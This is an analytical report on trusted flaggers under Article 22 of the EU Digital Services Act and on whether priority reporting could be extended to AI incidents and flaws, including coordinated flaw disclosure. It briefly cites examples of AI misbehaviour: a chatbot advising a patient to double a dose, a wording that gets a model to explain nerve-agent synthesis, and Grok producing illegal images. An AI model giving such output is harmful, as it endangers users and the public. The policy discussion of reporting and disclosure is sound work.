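# Trusted flaggers under the EU Digital Services Act as a model for AI incident reporting

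## What is a trusted flagger, and how does an organisation become one?

A trusted flagger is an expert organisation that gets priority under EU law when it reports illegal content in its field. Online platforms must deal with its reports before those from the general public. This priority comes from Article 22 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on how online services must deal with illegal content and related risks. It helps platforms decide which reports to read first, since order of arrival is a poor guide when careful reports from specialists are mixed with mistaken and malicious ones. AI developers, the companies that build AI models and systems, face the same problem. Some of the reports they receive concern an AI incident, a real-world event in which an AI system has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. An example is a chatbot telling a patient to double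 a dose, which puts the patient in hospital. Other reports concern an AI flaw, a condition or behaviour of the system that allows someone to violate a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has followed. For example, a wording that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is a flaw, even if only the researcher who found it has ever typed it.

Whether the DSA's answer could also serve AI developers depends on its mechanics, which are narrower than the name "trusted flagger" suggests.

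### Flagging before the law

Platforms gave some reporters priority for years before any EU law required it. Appelman and Leerssen (2022), in *On “Trusted” Flaggers*, surveyed these private arrangements, of which YouTube's was the best documented. YouTube's programme admitted individuals, government agencies and non-governmental organisations with proven expertise in some part of its community guidelines, such as child safety. YouTube reviewed members' flags first, though by the usual process. It also gave members a tool for reporting many videos at once, let them see its decisions and stayed in contact with them. Flags had to concern breaches of YouTube's own rules rather than national law. Members signed non-disclosure agreements, and outsiders could not find out who the members were, how many there were or how often their flags led to removal.

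Meta has a similar Trusted Partner Programme, open to organisations with expertise in any policy area. A European Commission study of May 2026 lists 47 such voluntary schemes (summarised in Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). Platforms ran 31 of them, civil society groups 12 and governmental organisations four. Those running the schemes often chose flaggers by reputation.

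Governments encouraged the practice too. Under a 2016 EU code of conduct on hate speech, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised to set up trusted flagger programmes. In the monitoring report for 2021, 1,306 of 4,353 notices went through channels reserved for trusted reporters, and platforms were only slightly more likely to remove content after those notices than after notices from ordinary users. The small gap may mean that platforms judged every notice on its merits, as they should, or that the trusted reporters were not much more accurate than anyone else.

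Appelman and Leerssen describe three competing readings of trusted flagging. The hopeful one is that flaggers bring expertise that platforms lack, including knowledge of local languages and cultures, and speak for groups that platforms serve badly. Critics see unaccountable power, because flaggers are asked to get content removed but not to protect lawful speech, and the organisations with the money and influence to flag at scale are mostly police forces and copyright holders. Appelman and Leerssen's own reading is that trusted flagging is largely a show of inclusion that doesn't change how platforms operate. They point out that TikTok's automated systems found 96.4% of the content it removed in the first half of 2020 before any user reported it, and that Facebook itself found 96.5% of the hate speech it removed in 2021.

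Those percentages are good evidence that flaggers account for little of the volume, but weaker evidence that they achieve little, because expert reports are most useful for material that automated systems miss. The worry about power has firmer support. Appelman and Leerssen write that "the more a party is trusted, the less it needs to flag", since some platforms have let copyright holders take material down directly and checked the removals afterwards, if at all.

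The DSA addresses part of this criticism. It replaces reputation with published criteria, and non-disclosure agreements with a public list, but only for organisations that a regulator accredits. Appelman and Leerssen objected that the bill would create a parallel structure and leave the private schemes alone. The final law does both. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* confirms that voluntary schemes may continue and new ones may start.

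### Winning the status

An organisation that wants platforms to read its reports sooner, such as a consumer group that looks for dangerous toys on online marketplaces, can apply to become a trusted flagger. Under Article 22, which Prighter's *Article 22 Trusted flaggers* reproduces in full, it must apply to the Digital Services Coordinator of its home country, the national regulator that enforces the DSA and awards, suspends and revokes the status. Organisations from outside the EU can't apply. Individuals can't either, which differs from YouTube's practice. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 22 Trusted Flaggers Guidance Document* (2024), the Irish regulator's guide for applicants, names likely candidates, including charities, trade associations, trade unions, fact-checkers, child-protection hotlines and some public bodies, though the place of public bodies in the scheme is disputed. Networks of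 organisations may apply together.

The applicant has to demonstrate three things:

- particular expertise and competence in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content;
- independence from any provider of online platforms;
- diligence, accuracy and objectivity in the way it submits notices.

The Irish checklist gives a fair idea of what counts as proof. For expertise, Coimisiún na Meán asks how the applicant appoints the people who will do the flagging, what their qualifications are, and whether it has a published record of earlier work. For independence, it asks for audited accounts, agreements with funders, the outside interests of directors and shareholders, and a sworn statement from a director that no funder has attached conditions that would affect the organisation's decisions. For diligence, it asks for written procedures, a policy on corrections and complaints, and, where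 the applicant has flagged content before, reports or letters of recommendation from platforms. A platform's recommendation therefore helps an applicant, even though the regulator is also checking the applicant's independence from platforms. This is reasonable because few others have seen the applicant's notices and can judge their quality, but it favours organisations that have already worked with platforms.

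Trusted flaggers must be independent of online platforms, but not of anyone else. An association of record companies can qualify even though its members gain from every successful notice, and so can a body that depends on a government. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression, asks in its *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* for flaggers to also disclose how they stay independent of law enforcement and other arms of the state. Under the current law, only the requirement to be objective guards against bias from commercial or government interests, and objectivity is much harder to check than a set of accounts.

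Coimisiún na Meán tries to decide within three to four months of receiving a complete file, and gives written reasons either way. Other regulators are less predictable. Article 22 sets no deadline for the decision and no expiry date for the status. Global Network Initiative describes the status as indefinite, but Ireland has awarded it for three years at a time, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*.

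Once the Vienna group has its status, the Austrian coordinator sends its name and contact details to the European Commission, which lists the group in a public database alongside the other accredited organisations (90 by early November 2026). Every online platform within the scope of Article 22 must recognise the status, wherever in the EU the platform is based, so a marketplace in Dublin can't ask the group to qualify again in Ireland.

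### What a platform must do with the notice

Anyone may send a platform a notice under Article 16 of the DSA, meaning a report that a specific item on the service is illegal. The Vienna group uses the same mechanism after accreditation as before, but the platform must now take "the necessary technical and organisational measures" to give the group's notices priority and to decide on them "without undue delay". The DSA does not define that phrase as a number of hours or days.

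The duty covers only notices within the flagger's designated area of expertise, so if the toy specialists report a racist post, their notice gets no priority. It also binds only online platforms, which are hosting services that spread their users' content to the public.

Priority means that the platform reviews a trusted flagger's notice sooner, but it gives the flagger no say over the result. If the group reports a doll with small detachable parts and the platform's reviewer concludes that the listing is lawful, the listing stays up. The European Commission describes the platform as solely responsible for the decision, and Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, notes that trusted flagger status does not include the power to order removal. National authorities issue orders to act against illegal content separately, under Article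 9. A busy reviewer may still defer to an accredited expert without looking very hard, and the wording of Article 22 would not show whether this happens.

In return for priority, the flagger must publish a report at least once a year giving the number of notices it sent, broken down by hosting provider, type of allegedly illegal content and the action the provider took. These reports should let outsiders compare how platforms respond to the same organisation, which nobody outside YouTube could do under the old programme.

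### Losing it

The process of removing a trusted flagger's status usually begins with a platform. If a platform has information that a flagger has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices, it must pass that information to the coordinator that awarded the status, with explanations and supporting documents. Some of the evidence will come from users who successfully complained that the platform should not have removed their posts. If the coordinator finds legitimate reasons to investigate and opens an investigation on this basis, it must suspend the flagger until the investigation ends.

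Suspension therefore comes before any finding of fault. A platform could in principle use a complaint to remove a troublesome flagger from the priority queue temporarily, but it would first have to persuade the coordinator, and a handful of mistakes would not be enough. The coordinator must then investigate without undue delay, which the Act also does not quantify.

Coordinators can also investigate on their own initiative or after receiving information from third parties. Article 22 doesn't provide for automatic suspension in those cases. After any investigation, the coordinator must revoke the status if the organisation no longer meets the three conditions for receiving it, but must first give the organisation a chance to respond to the findings.

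### The draft guidelines of May 2026

These rules leave much for 27 national regulators and many platforms to interpret, including how accurate notices must be and how quickly platforms must handle them to give them priority. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026), published for consultation on 29 May, offer guidance on awarding and suspending the status, handling notices, and reporting.

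Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, quotes the Commission's view that the process for awarding trusted flagger status "should not be too complex, lengthy, burdensome" and welcomes a common application form for all Member States. Coordinators could take applications out of order to fill gaps in neglected fields. Money from a platform would not by itself disqualify an applicant. This matters to child-protection hotlines, some of which have worked with platforms for decades, according to the *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026) by eco, a German internet industry association that runs such a hotline.

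Private applicants with commercial interests and no public-interest mission could face closer scrutiny, for instance of how their accuracy rate compares with others in the same field. eco objects that commercial work need not make anyone careless. A firm that reports phishing sites for paying clients loses those clients, and its credibility with platforms, if it keeps raising false alarms. This seems right for phishing, where a false alarm is fairly easy to spot. The argument is less convincing for copyright, where the client may be happy to see a lawful parody removed. Appelman and Leerssen found hardly any incentive for rights holders to hold back, so the extra scrutiny looks justified there.

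The most detailed part of the draft concerns how platforms handle notices, and BVDW (2026), the German Association for the Digital Economy, reviews it almost paragraph by paragraph. The Commission would have platforms verify who is sending a notice, for example through two-factor authentication, set up staffed contact points and dedicated channels, and let flaggers submit notices through an API, a direct connection between the two organisations' software. It also comes close to defining priority in measurable terms, by proposing that platforms should, on average, process a trusted flagger's notice faster than other notices about the same type of illegal content. BVDW would prefer the median, since a few hard cases can distort an average. Both measures are relative, so a platform that handles all notices slowly could meet the standard by handling those from trusted flaggers slightly faster.

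The Commission repeats in the draft that priority must not replace the platform's own careful assessment. It also wants platforms to tell users when a restriction on their content followed a trusted flagger's notice. Appelman and Leerssen called for this in 2022 as a bare minimum, so that people could contest the decision at its source. The template for flaggers' annual reports is far more detailed than the yearly totals in Article 22. It has an entry for each notice, showing the legal provision at issue, whether the platform disputed the notice and what action the platform took.

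When platforms report a flagger for bad notices, the Commission would ask them for a detailed assessment with specific points of evidence. eco thinks platforms should provide substantial evidence and the coordinator should assess it. But a complaint can lead to a flagger being suspended for the length of an investigation, which is a reason to require a fairly well-supported complaint. Euroconsumers, writing from the flaggers' side, wants coordinators to treat a first lapse differently from repeated failure when they consider revoking a flagger's status.

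BVDW's main objection is that the Commission lacks the legal authority to issue part of the draft guidelines. Article 22(8) allows it to issue guidelines on paragraphs 2, 6 and 7, which cover the award, suspension and revocation of trusted flagger status. It does not list paragraph 1, which contains the duty to give priority to trusted flaggers' notices. Yet the draft has a whole chapter on that duty, including contact points, channels and software connections that the law does not mention. The dedicated channels fit especially poorly, because Article 22(1) refers to notices that arrive through the ordinary Article 16 mechanism. The Commission in effect replies that this part is only "interpretative guidance", and the draft states that it is non-binding. BVDW answers that regulators and auditors will treat it as a benchmark anyway.

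BVDW's reading of the text is stronger, and it is probably right about the auditors too. Guidelines could still be a good idea, and both associations want common rules for awarding the status. The case for such rules is strong because the status holds across the EU, so a lenient coordinator in one country creates duties for platforms in all the others. eco reports that some coordinators have accredited several organisations within months, while others have large backlogs and no public timetable. BVDW even asks for more guidance on when the priority duty begins, because the draft leaves unclear whether this is when the coordinator makes the award or when the flagger's name appears in the Commission's database. The main dispute is over how far the Commission may go in telling platforms how to run their intake. Guidelines that required faster decisions, stated how to measure them, and let each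 platform choose how to achieve them would meet most of BVDW's complaint without making priority meaningless.

The Commission has been slow to finalise its trusted flagger guidelines. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Trusted flagger guidance under EU Digital Services Act* that, in March 2025, a Commission official expected them to be adopted by the end of that year. The consultation on the draft did not close until 10 July 2026. When Jahangir wrote about the guidelines on 18 November 2026, they were still a draft, and the Commission said it planned to adopt the final version before the end of the year.

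## What have the first years of trusted flagging shown?

The DSA has applied to all online platforms for almost three years, but there are still no final guidelines on trusted flaggers. National coordinators have accredited organisations anyway, and some of these now publish figures on how platforms treat their notices. Most of the evidence comes from the flaggers. It shows clearly what resources the work takes, but much less clearly whether accreditation gets illegal content taken down faster.

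### From one flagger to 90

The scheme started slowly. In May 2024, about three months after the DSA began to apply to all platforms, Goldberger (2024) wrote in *Europe's Digital Services Act* of frequently refreshing the European Commission's page to see who had received trusted flagger status. Finland had accredited a copyright-protection centre on 7 March, but the next award on the Commission's list dates from June. Of the 71 organisations on that list at the end of March 2026, 19 received the status in 2024, 41 in 2025 and 11 in the first three months of 2026.

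Coverage was patchy too. Half of the member states still had no trusted flagger in July 2025, according to Euronews' *Web content checkers still missing from half of EU member states* (2025). Jahangir reports 90 trusted flaggers across 22 member states by 6 November 2026, which leaves five countries with none. Because the status holds across the EU, a flagger from another country can report content aimed at those five, but it may not know the language or the national law.

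Many flaggers cover several fields. Scams and fraud, cyber violence and illegal speech are the most common, each appearing in 25 of the 71 entries. Child protection and intellectual property appear in 23 each. The child-protection flaggers are largely hotlines and children's charities, while copyright bodies and private anti-piracy firms make up most of the intellectual property group. There are also anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers and consumer organisations, though Euroconsumers complains that consumer groups are "only marginally represented". Some flaggers have a very narrow focus, such as an animal-welfare charity accredited by France and a pesticide industry association accredited by Lithuania, which looks for illegal products. Ireland accredited three organisations together that give a fair picture of the mix. According to Telecompaper, they are a Jewish representative council,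 a music rights body and an internet hotline.

A few trusted flaggers are public bodies, including financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal that report scams. In March 2026 Latvia accredited CERT.LV, its computer emergency response team, to flag cyber violence. But such teams normally deal with hacked systems and software vulnerabilities, so CERT.LV probably has more experience than any other trusted flagger with reports resembling those about AI flaws.

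### Working as a trusted flagger

The fullest account of the work comes from Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*. In October 2025 they emailed all 46 organisations then on the list. Seven agreed to take part, and the researchers interviewed eight of their staff for about an hour per organisation. They also studied the organisations' websites. Several interviewees asked to meet other flaggers, so the researchers held a 90-minute online workshop, which seven people from five of the organisations attended. The researchers had sorted the interviews into six themes:

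- obstacles that platforms put in the way;
- limited staff, money and training;
- uneven coordination with regulators;
- the effect of platforms' incentives on outcomes;
- the difficulty of deciding what is illegal;
- public records that misrepresent the flaggers' work.

Nobody at the workshop disputed any of them.

One team lead said accreditation took six to seven months, with questions and paperwork that took up more than 200 hours of several people's time. Trusted flagger status brought no money. At one organisation, DSA work is an extra task with no budget of its own, and at another, whoever has time does it. One interviewee knew of organisations that don't apply because they know they won't be paid.

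Flagging is laborious. A flagger has to find the content, work out which law it breaks, save the evidence and write the notice. It must then log when the platform confirmed receipt and when the content came down, partly because it needs these dates for its annual report. Several organisations use software, some of it AI-driven, to scan platforms for suspect material, but people still check the results, and at one organisation two people review every item. Another organisation worried about court cases in which a platform would have to discredit the flagger's evidence, a serious risk for people who are in effect working for free.

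Trusted flaggers spend much of their effort coping with the platforms' different reporting systems. One interviewee said that Meta accepts only 20 links at a time, whereas the organisation used to send its reports by email and get a reaction. Another described a platform that sends a link to a form, which can be accessed for one hour and accepts ten addresses. One platform demanded a personal phone number to open an account. Some interviewees suspected that platforms make reporting hard on purpose, because removals cost them revenue. Sekwenz and colleagues leave open whether platforms are indifferent or still learning how to comply. The limits are hard to defend, because a cap on links makes sense as protection against spam from strangers, but a regulator has already vetted these senders.

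Ordinary users have similar problems. According to heise online's *Digital Services Act*, the German consumer federation vzbv, itself a trusted flagger, found that the largest platforms' reporting channels for consumers do not always comply with the DSA.

A flagger's success also depends on the kind of content it reports. A flagger of intellectual property violations reported "a very high success rate" and explained that such cases are more clear-cut than political content. Others had to deal with accounts that only link to illegal material elsewhere, or with Instagram posts that disappear before anyone can document them. One flagger said that platforms had responded to notices citing specific laws by saying that the content did not violate their terms of service, which did not address whether it was illegal.

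This confusion may also distort the public record. Platforms must explain their moderation decisions in "statements of reasons", which the Commission collects in a public database. When Sekwenz and colleagues showed interviewees the database's figures for trusted flaggers, several did not recognise their own work in them. One thought the database held perhaps fewer than ten of the tens of reports their organisation had made. This may be because platforms remove the content but record it as a breach of their own rules. If so, researchers who rely on the database will undercount what trusted flaggers achieve.

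The evidence from Sekwenz and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that trusted flagger status increases "the speed and likelihood of platform action". They measured neither, and some interviewees said that the new channels were slower than the old informal ones. Workshop participants could not agree on when to start measuring response time, since a platform may acknowledge a notice some time after the flagger sends it. The interviews better support a different benefit, that accredited organisations can take an uncooperative platform to the coordinator or the Commission. One interviewee gave this as a reason for needing the status.

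The sample is also small. Only seven of the 46 accredited organisations (15%) took part, after a single email with no reminder. Those with grievances may have been the most likely to reply. Many of the organisations had held the status only briefly. The researchers did not interview platforms or regulators, so the study could not establish why the forms have such limits or how many of the notices were poor. The last two interviews produced no new codes (the labels researchers attach to passages when they look for themes). This suggests that the seven organisations had much in common, but it does not show that the other 39 would agree with them.

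### One flagger's year in numbers

Trusted flaggers send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large online platforms receive. The figure seems to come from the Commission, since Euroconsumers gives it while summarising the draft guidelines, next to the Commission's view that trusted flaggers matter because of the "quality and reliability" of their notices. With so small a share, a large platform can hardly argue that giving these notices priority overwhelms its reviewers. The small share also limits what the scheme can do for everyone else, because platforms still have to sort the other 99.9% by some other means.

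e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* shows what a busy flagger gets for its effort. e-Enfance is a French child-protection association that runs the 3018 helpline, and it became France's first trusted flagger in November 2024. It says that it sends more notices to social media platforms than any other trusted flagger in Europe. In 2025 it made 4,150 requests for the removal of accounts or content, but only 1,946 of them fell under Article 22. Another 2,199 concerned private messaging services and five concerned other hosting services, neither of which owe trusted flaggers any priority. More than half of the association's removal work was therefore outside the scheme, although the children affected would hardly care whether a humiliating photograph was spreading on a public page or in a group chat.

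A report takes e-Enfance 60 to 75 minutes on average. If that holds for the 1,946 priority requests, they took roughly 1,950 to 2,430 hours, which is more than a full-time job for one person. The results varied greatly by platform:

| Platform | How trusted flaggers report | Notices | Removals | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Dedicated portal | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Instagram | Dedicated portal | 326 | 181 | 56% |
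| Snapchat | Dedicated email or form | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| X | General form or email that mentions trusted flaggers | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Blogger | Dedicated email or form | 63 | 34 | 54% |
| YouTube | Dedicated email or form | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| Discord | Dedicated portal | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Telegram | Dedicated email or form | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Roblox | General form or email that mentions trusted flaggers | 7 | 0 | 0% |

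(For Blogger, e-Enfance states a removal rate of 70%, but its own counts give 54%.)

Together these nine platforms removed 1,239 of the 1,841 reported items (67%), but TikTok accounted for most of the removals. The other eight removed 394 of 820 (48%), so an expert child-protection body whose notices have legal priority failed to get about half of the content it reported to them removed. Platforms replied to notices much more often than they removed content. X, for example, answered every notice but removed less than a quarter of the reported content.

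Platforms with better channels do not reliably remove more content either. Discord has a dedicated portal where flaggers can track their notices and appeal, but it removed fewer than half of the items. Telegram offers only a dedicated email or form and removed four in five. Sites with no working way to report anything are at the bottom of e-Enfance's six-level ranking of channels. Services such as Temu and Twitch rank just above them because their general forms don't mention trusted flaggers, so a priority notice may end up in the ordinary queue.

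Removal rates are an unreliable way to rank platforms by compliance, because a low rate has at least two possible causes. The platform may have ignored good notices, or it may have judged, perhaps correctly, that some of the content was legal. Nobody independent checked the 1,946 requests. The mix of content also differs between platforms, and we can learn very little about Roblox from seven notices.

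The figures on delay are even less informative. Some platforms dealt with notices within hours, while others took several weeks or never replied. That range is wide enough to justify e-Enfance's request that platforms state a maximum processing time. But it can't show whether accreditation led to faster responses without a comparison to ordinary users' notices about similar content on the same platform.

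### Should a border agency be a trusted flagger?

Flaggers complain that platforms ignore them, but civil liberties groups worry that platforms will comply too readily when the flagger is a state body. The Commission gave them a specific reason to worry on 27 October 2026, when it proposed a reform of Frontex, the EU's border agency. As Jahangir explains, Frontex would get a centre to monitor public social media posts, notify platforms of illegal material and seek trusted flagger status. The Commission says this is necessary because smuggling networks use social media to organise unauthorised border crossings. Frontex would be the first EU agency and the first law enforcement body with the status. It could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content or hand over information about individual users.

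Five months earlier, in paragraph 31 of its draft guidelines, the Commission had advised against something very similar. It said that authorities that can issue removal orders "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". Only authorities without that power, or departments that lack it and are sufficiently autonomous from the rest of their authority, should qualify. In one of the Commission's two examples, a coordinator rightly turns down a market surveillance authority that can order removals, because platforms would not know in which capacity it was writing to them. In the other, a platform wrongly treats notices from an autonomous department as orders, even though the department can't issue any.

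Free-expression groups had asked for strict limits on trusted flagger status before Frontex came up. In July, *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission* (York, 2026) argued that law enforcement should generally not have the status, because platforms may treat its notices as removal orders. The same month, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition, called the priority given to flaggers' notices a form of privileged access to moderation systems, and feared that governments would use it to get content removed without the usual oversight (*GNI urges European Commission to strengthen safeguards against government misuse*, 2026).

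On 17 November the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and 27 other organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the Frontex plan (Gullo, 2026, *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status*). They predict that platforms will treat the agency's notices as "proxy takedown orders". They also doubt that national authorities would stay independent when an EU agency asks them for an order, or that users would learn what had happened in time to contest it.

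The Commission replies that its proposal respects the distinction between a notice and an order. It has a point if paragraph 31 is read literally, because the paragraph concerns authorities that can issue orders, and Frontex could only request them. Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe therefore went somewhat beyond the wording of the draft guidelines when she told Jahangir that the proposal contradicts them.

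But the Commission's second example undermines its defence, because there the platform obeys a body that has no power to issue orders. A platform that hears from Frontex will know that the agency can go to a national authority next, so it has a strong reason to comply before that happens. The critics have the better argument on substance. Paragraph 31 would be a stronger safeguard if it also covered bodies that can formally request orders, but it still would not bind the coordinator that had to decide on Frontex's application.

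Frontex would monitor disinformation and the "instrumentalisation" of migration, as well as smuggling and violence at borders. This adds to the concern because much disinformation is legal, and trusted flaggers may report only illegal content. An MEP quoted in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the plan would put online speech "under a border agency's watch". The financial supervisors that are already trusted flaggers raise some of the same questions about state power, but a fake investment advert is much less likely to be protected speech than a post about migration.

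### Rights holders and the question of money

Copyright holders gain from removals and have little reason to spare lawful posts. The doubts about them matter because about a third of the listed flaggers cover intellectual property. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Private companies can become ‘trusted flaggers,’ EU digital law draft guidance says* that rights holders could still qualify under the Commission's draft, but would face the closer scrutiny planned for commercial applicants.

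Another answer is that copyright cases are often easy to judge, as the interviewee with the very high success rate suggested. Pirated films probably are, but a success rate measures only how often platforms agreed with the flagger. Careless notices will also succeed if reviewers defer to the sender. How often platforms restore content after users complain would be a better test.

The lack of funding makes the problem worse. Trusted flagger status takes hundreds of hours to obtain and pays nothing, so it suits organisations that profit from removals or already have a public budget. Sekwenz and colleagues expect that some causes will never find a flagger for this reason. e-Enfance proposes that very large platforms and search engines pay into a European fund for flaggers that protect fundamental rights, modelled on the fee they already pay for the Commission's supervision. A common fund would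 keep flaggers from depending on any single platform. But e-Enfance's first suggested criterion for dividing the money is the volume of qualified reports, which would give charities a financial incentive to flag more, much like the one critics object to in rights holders. Basing payments on capacity and accuracy, which e-Enfance also lists as criteria, would remove most of that incentive.

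## Who has proposed priority status for people who report AI harms?

Hacker, Engel and Mauer proposed using trusted flaggers for AI in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, presented at a conference in June 2023. Nine months later, Finland made the first accreditation under Article 22, to its copyright-protection centre. Very few people have repeated the proposal. The clearest later example, *Beyond Intermediaries* by Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo (Verfassungsblog, 2026), mentions trusted flaggers in a single sentence. Most people who want better reporting of AI harms have asked for something else, usually a channel that treats every reporter alike.

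### Extending the DSA to generative models

Hacker and his co-authors wanted to close a gap in the DSA. The Act applies to intermediary services, which are "mere conduits" such as internet access providers, caching services that keep temporary copies of data, and hosting services that store what users give them. A generative AI model is none of these. If a user asks a chatbot for a joke about an ethnic minority, the model writes the joke, so the company isn't hosting anybody else's content.

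Hacker and colleagues therefore proposed extending the core of the DSA's content moderation rules to these models, including notice and action (the duty to accept reports of illegal content and decide on them) and trusted flaggers. They also argued for audits, based on the DSA's requirement that the largest services assess and reduce systemic risks. Under these rules, an accredited anti-racism group could send the developer both the request and the joke, and the developer would have to look at them before complaints from the general public.

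The EU was still negotiating its AI Act at the time, and the final law adopted only part of this approach. It imposes transparency and risk management duties on developers of general-purpose models but doesn't require them to give outside reporters priority. Bassini and Palumbo point out that the Act's recitals coordinate risk management with the DSA but leave content moderation unsettled. The Act's closest equivalent to priority status is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a model that a panel of scientists sends to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models.

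### Is there anything to take down?

Platforms can delete a post after accepting a notice, but Zhang (2024) argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that chatbot companies have no remedy this easy, and that takedown rules borrowed from copyright law would suffer "transplant rejection". In Zhang's view, those rules work for copyright because the copying happens in public, the evidence is fairly clear and removal is easy, none of which is true of chatbots.

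Zhang's weakest point is the one about publicity. Zhang argues that most chatbot conversations are private, so there is no spread to stop, and that a false answer may not harm a user who is critical enough to doubt it. But a patient who doubles a dose on a chatbot's advice can end up in hospital even if no one else saw the conversation, and the same model may be giving the same advice to many other people.

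Zhang's worry about clarity is more serious, because people disagree about which answers are biased or misleading, and companies could be overwhelmed by subjective complaints. But Zhang is considering lay users, and accreditation is meant to select people who know the law and can document a breach. The objection is therefore weaker against trusted flaggers than against a general complaints system, at least while the flaggers report only clearly illegal output. It still applies to harmful but lawful answers, which probably include much bad medical advice.

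Cost is the hardest point to answer. Zhang expects complaints to force researchers to spend an inordinate amount of time cleaning datasets and retraining models, only to produce answers that many users still dislike. There are cheaper remedies for some cases. Zhang cites a proposal by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh for "notice-and-blocking" of false and defamatory statements, and a filter on the model's output could block a specific lie about a named person without any retraining. But a filter would do much less about a wording that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the next person can word the request differently. (Volokh's scheme, like the privacy and copyright schemes that Zhang also lists, resembles the DSA's ordinary notices rather than its trusted flaggers.)

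Zhang objects only to making reporting channels compulsory, arguing that companies already run them to keep their customers. This reasonably explains how companies treat complaints from customers, but it is less reassuring for someone defamed by a chatbot they have never used.

### The case for applying the DSA anyway

Bassini and Palumbo accept that the DSA fits generative AI badly, but they would still apply it or write a special regime based on it. They were responding to investigations into illegal content generated by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The Commission can use the DSA against X, but perhaps not against Grok itself. They find it paradoxical that the DSA's safeguards should apply to a chatbot inside a large platform but not to a standalone one.

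They also explain why the AI Act does not fill the gap. Its rules on systemic risk apply to the model, whereas many harms depend on the product around it. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, the developer can test the model and add safety filters, but someone also has to design the warnings that users see and decide when the service should end a conversation or contact emergency services. An outside expert who reports a dangerous conversation may have found a fault in either the model or the product.

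In return for these duties, Bassini and Palumbo would give AI companies the protection from liability that hosts have for their users' content. This seems a large concession, because hosts are protected for material that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot company's own system writes every answer. Trusted flagging doesn't require this exchange. Legislators could oblige developers to read expert reports first and leave liability as it is, and they could do so through the special regime that Bassini and Palumbo mention as an alternative.

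### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought it under the DSA's strictest rules. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this designation, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine put the users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

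Those duties do not include priority for trusted flaggers, because Article 22 binds only online platforms. A trusted flagger who reports a ChatGPT answer to OpenAI therefore has no more right to a quick decision than anyone else. Other DSA duties also apply only to online platforms. PPC Land gives the example of Article 26, which requires platforms, but not search engines, to label each advertisement as it appears.

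A Commission source told Stieffatre, in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, that the Commission did not call ChatGPT a platform because it resembles a search engine, in that it can direct users to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot integrated into a social network, as Grok is. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* notes that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content, which could have given OpenAI a host's protection from liability.

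The designation may not cover most of what people do with ChatGPT. The Next Web reports that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under it, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The Commission had not yet published the full decision when that article appeared. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the designation could be read more broadly, because OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search service, and the chat function could be one of them. That reading would widen OpenAI's risk assessment, but it would not make ChatGPT an online platform.

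For now, trusted flaggers can get priority for AI output only after someone posts it on a platform. If a child-protection hotline with trusted flagger status finds an illegal image on X that was made with Grok, X must give the hotline's notice priority. Article 22 does not require anyone to find out why Grok produced the image. If the image never leaves a private conversation, the hotline's report gets no priority.

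Designation will let vetted researchers request data from OpenAI for studies of systemic risk. That may help them discover problems, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to read their reports first.

### Open reporting, without a privileged class

The main alternative to trusted flagging is a plan that would make reporting easier and safer for everyone. Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors published it in 2025 as *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, and Longpre and Appel summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Longpre says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that people now either email a flaw to the developer and never hear about it again, or shame the company on social media.

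The plan begins with a standard flaw report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the flaw violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the reporter should also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad answer, because the rate may be one in five or one in five thousand. Tags help the developer decide what to fix first. Priority therefore depends on what the report contains, whereas under Article 22 it depends on who sends the report.

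Longpre and Appel also want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules of engagement. Many terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which careful testing may require. Stanford HAI adds that researchers need protection from punitive account bans. DSA flaggers need such protection less because much of what they report is on public pages. A researcher who has to break a developer's terms to find a flaw will probably care more about protection from lawsuits than about a faster reply.

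The last part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center. A trick that works on one model often works on others, but researchers may report it to only one company. The centre would pass each report to every affected developer and, where relevant, to app makers, hosting services and government agencies. It would also set a delay before publication to give them time to fix the flaw.

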